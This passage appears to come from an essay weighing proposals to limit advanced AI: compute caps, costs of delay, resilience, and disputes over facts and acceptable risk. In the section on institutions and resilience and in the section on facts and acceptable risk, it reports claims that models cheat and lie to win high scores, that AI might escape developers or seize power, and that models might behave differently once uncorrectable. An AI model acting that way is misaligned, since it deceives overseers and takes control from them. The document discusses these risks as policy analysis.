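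Limits on computing would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that initially took 10^27 operations would take about 10^25 after five years. The agency would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to exclude such a system, and by then many more computers could reach the lower cap. Caps would therefore give developers and governments some years, which they would have to use.

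Some people in the AI industry now say they want to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Clark reports that about 1,337 employees have asked the US government to help them pace its development. The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario has proposed that superintelligence should arrive over perhaps a decade rather than a single year (Axios, 2026, *First look*).

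Companies can easily make calls like these while they keep releasing stronger models. Still, the calls suggest that many developers feel stuck in the race. Aguirre admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want don't have a great record. Countries have more often given up a weapon because they decided for themselves that they didn't want it. An agreement on AI probably depends on China and the United States each deciding separately that they don't want the technology.

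### Narrow systems and mass harm

A drug-design model that proposes nerve agents is narrow and does not act on its own, so it would face only light rules under the three-way test. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology model should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants to restrict which powerful models companies may publish for anyone to modify, since users can remove the safeguards.

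These additions are sensible, but they limit dangerous knowledge and access, and don't follow from the idea that danger comes from combining three properties. The properties matter for loss of control, but misuse depends far more on what a system knows and who can use it.

Supervision doesn't help if the people supervising the AI are the ones misusing it. Franzen, a journalist, worries much less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. A police state could use narrow, obedient systems that recognise faces and read messages, with an officer approving every arrest. Aguirre therefore treats concentration of power as a separate danger, which would remain after a ban on superintelligence. He suggests putting some AI under public ownership and giving AI assistants a legal duty to put their users first.

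### What would people lose by waiting?

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by limiting AI to narrow or supervised systems, because most of the benefits don't need a general agent. He points out that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind GPT-4. He thinks biologists with excellent tools could make great progress, though he accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that if people wait until AI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas a mistake could be permanent.

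"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime. A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would halve that number, and that a one-year delay simply postpones the improvement by a year. The delay would cost 30 million lives. Human extinction would cost 8 billion, so the delay saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

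```
30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points
```

Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. On that estimate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed only about a twenty-seventh of the risk. If the chance is one in 1,000, a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

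The calculation leaves out future generations, and people who count them would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. It also counts every death equally, although someone who dies of heart disease at 85 loses fewer years than a child killed in a catastrophe would. And a delay might not reduce the risk, because if only the careful companies stopped, less careful ones might catch up.

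### Can a law measure generality and autonomy?

Aguirre defines a strongly autonomous system as one that can do complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much supervision, or that someone could easily adapt to do so. Without the second half of this definition, a company could avoid it by releasing a model as a chatbot and leaving its customers to connect the tools. But the second half also means that almost any good language model now counts as strongly autonomous, because developers need only add the kind of harness that coding agents use.

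He defines strong intelligence in a general system as matching human experts across a broad range of tasks. A regulator could point to the mathematics and programming tasks that AI does better than most experts, while a company could point to Epoch AI's tests, in which the best models fell short of the standard for Epoch's own employees. Whether the leading agents of 2026 belong in his second-highest tier could depend on which tests the regulator chose, and companies would lobby hard over that choice.

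Computing power is much easier to measure, so Aguirre uses it for the outright ban. But it is a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Laws often set cutoffs for things that vary by degree. Regulators decide which medicines need a prescription, although no sharp boundary separates safe drugs from risky ones. They can do this partly because drug companies have to supply the evidence. Under Aguirre's safety cases, a developer who wants lighter rules likewise has to show that a system is narrow or passive. Vague terms then hurt the developer more than the public. People who think the danger is serious will favor this arrangement, while others will see it as a way to ban useful products without proof of harm.

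### Institutions and resilience

Arvind Narayanan is known for his own three-way trade-off, but he doesn't favour a general limit on capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this slower pace will determine how fast AI affects the world.

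In medicine, for example, optimists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the next question is how regulators could make them faster without making them worse.

They criticise people who would slow AI, arguing that these people and the companies that build it both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so that the only question left is how fast it arrives. They also object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

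If they are right about bottlenecks, the arguments for and against a pause in AI development are both weaker. A pause would sacrifice less than the calculation above suggests, because cures would be slow to reach patients anyway. It would also gain less, because the danger would develop more slowly.

Their alternative is a wide set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping models away from bad actors or on training every model to behave well. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are a good example, because a repaired flaw is useless to any attacker, whether a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped its developer.

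Building resilience takes time, though, and Christiano doubts there is enough. He thinks an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and perhaps succeed. He wants developers to slow down now, while they work on the security and risk management they would need in order to stop later. He says that today's training methods increasingly produce models that cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalizing them for it sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

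Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, which is close to what Aguirre wants. Unlike Aguirre, they thought staying in control didn't require drastic measures, and that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly by people from both camps, recommends that nobody let AI control critical systems by itself or improve itself without monitoring, and that developers be open about what they build and accept independent audits. All of the signatories also accept that training alone can't make AI safe. The recommendations limit autonomy where failure would be worst, but not for most general-purpose agents.

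### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them. Others would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon speed up its own development enormously? | Factual | Tests of open-ended research, and measurements inside companies |
| Can people control a system that is better than they are at most things? | Factual | Experiments with weaker systems, though these may not predict stronger ones |
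| Could countries verify limits on computing? | Factual | Trials of monitored chips |
| Would resilience improve fast enough? | Factual | Records of how quickly hospitals, banks and others repair known flaws |
| How large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for earlier benefits? | Acceptable risk | Public debate and voting |
| Who has to prove their case, the developer or the critic? | Acceptable risk | Public debate and voting |

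The first question probably divides the experts most. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The group sees a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended work. Christiano expects AI to automate AI research much as it has automated mathematics, with far faster progress within a year or two. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models, which should make this question easier to judge.

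The second question is harder because the experiment that would settle it is the one Aguirre wants to prevent. A system that obeys while people can still correct it may behave differently once they can't. If evidence can't settle the question beforehand, the decision depends on whether it seems worse to give up benefits over a danger that wasn't real or to build something nobody can stop.

Christiano estimates a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Few people would accept those odds for faster medical progress. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 might accept it, as people accept the risks of other technologies. But the comparison is imperfect, because most of the people a catastrophe would affect have no say in how fast companies build AI, whereas aeroplane passengers choose to fly.

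In a poll of 1,004 likely US voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% wanted fast development with light regulation. A ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe was supported by 69%. The campaigners who published the poll had an interest in the answers, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a treatment their own family was waiting for.
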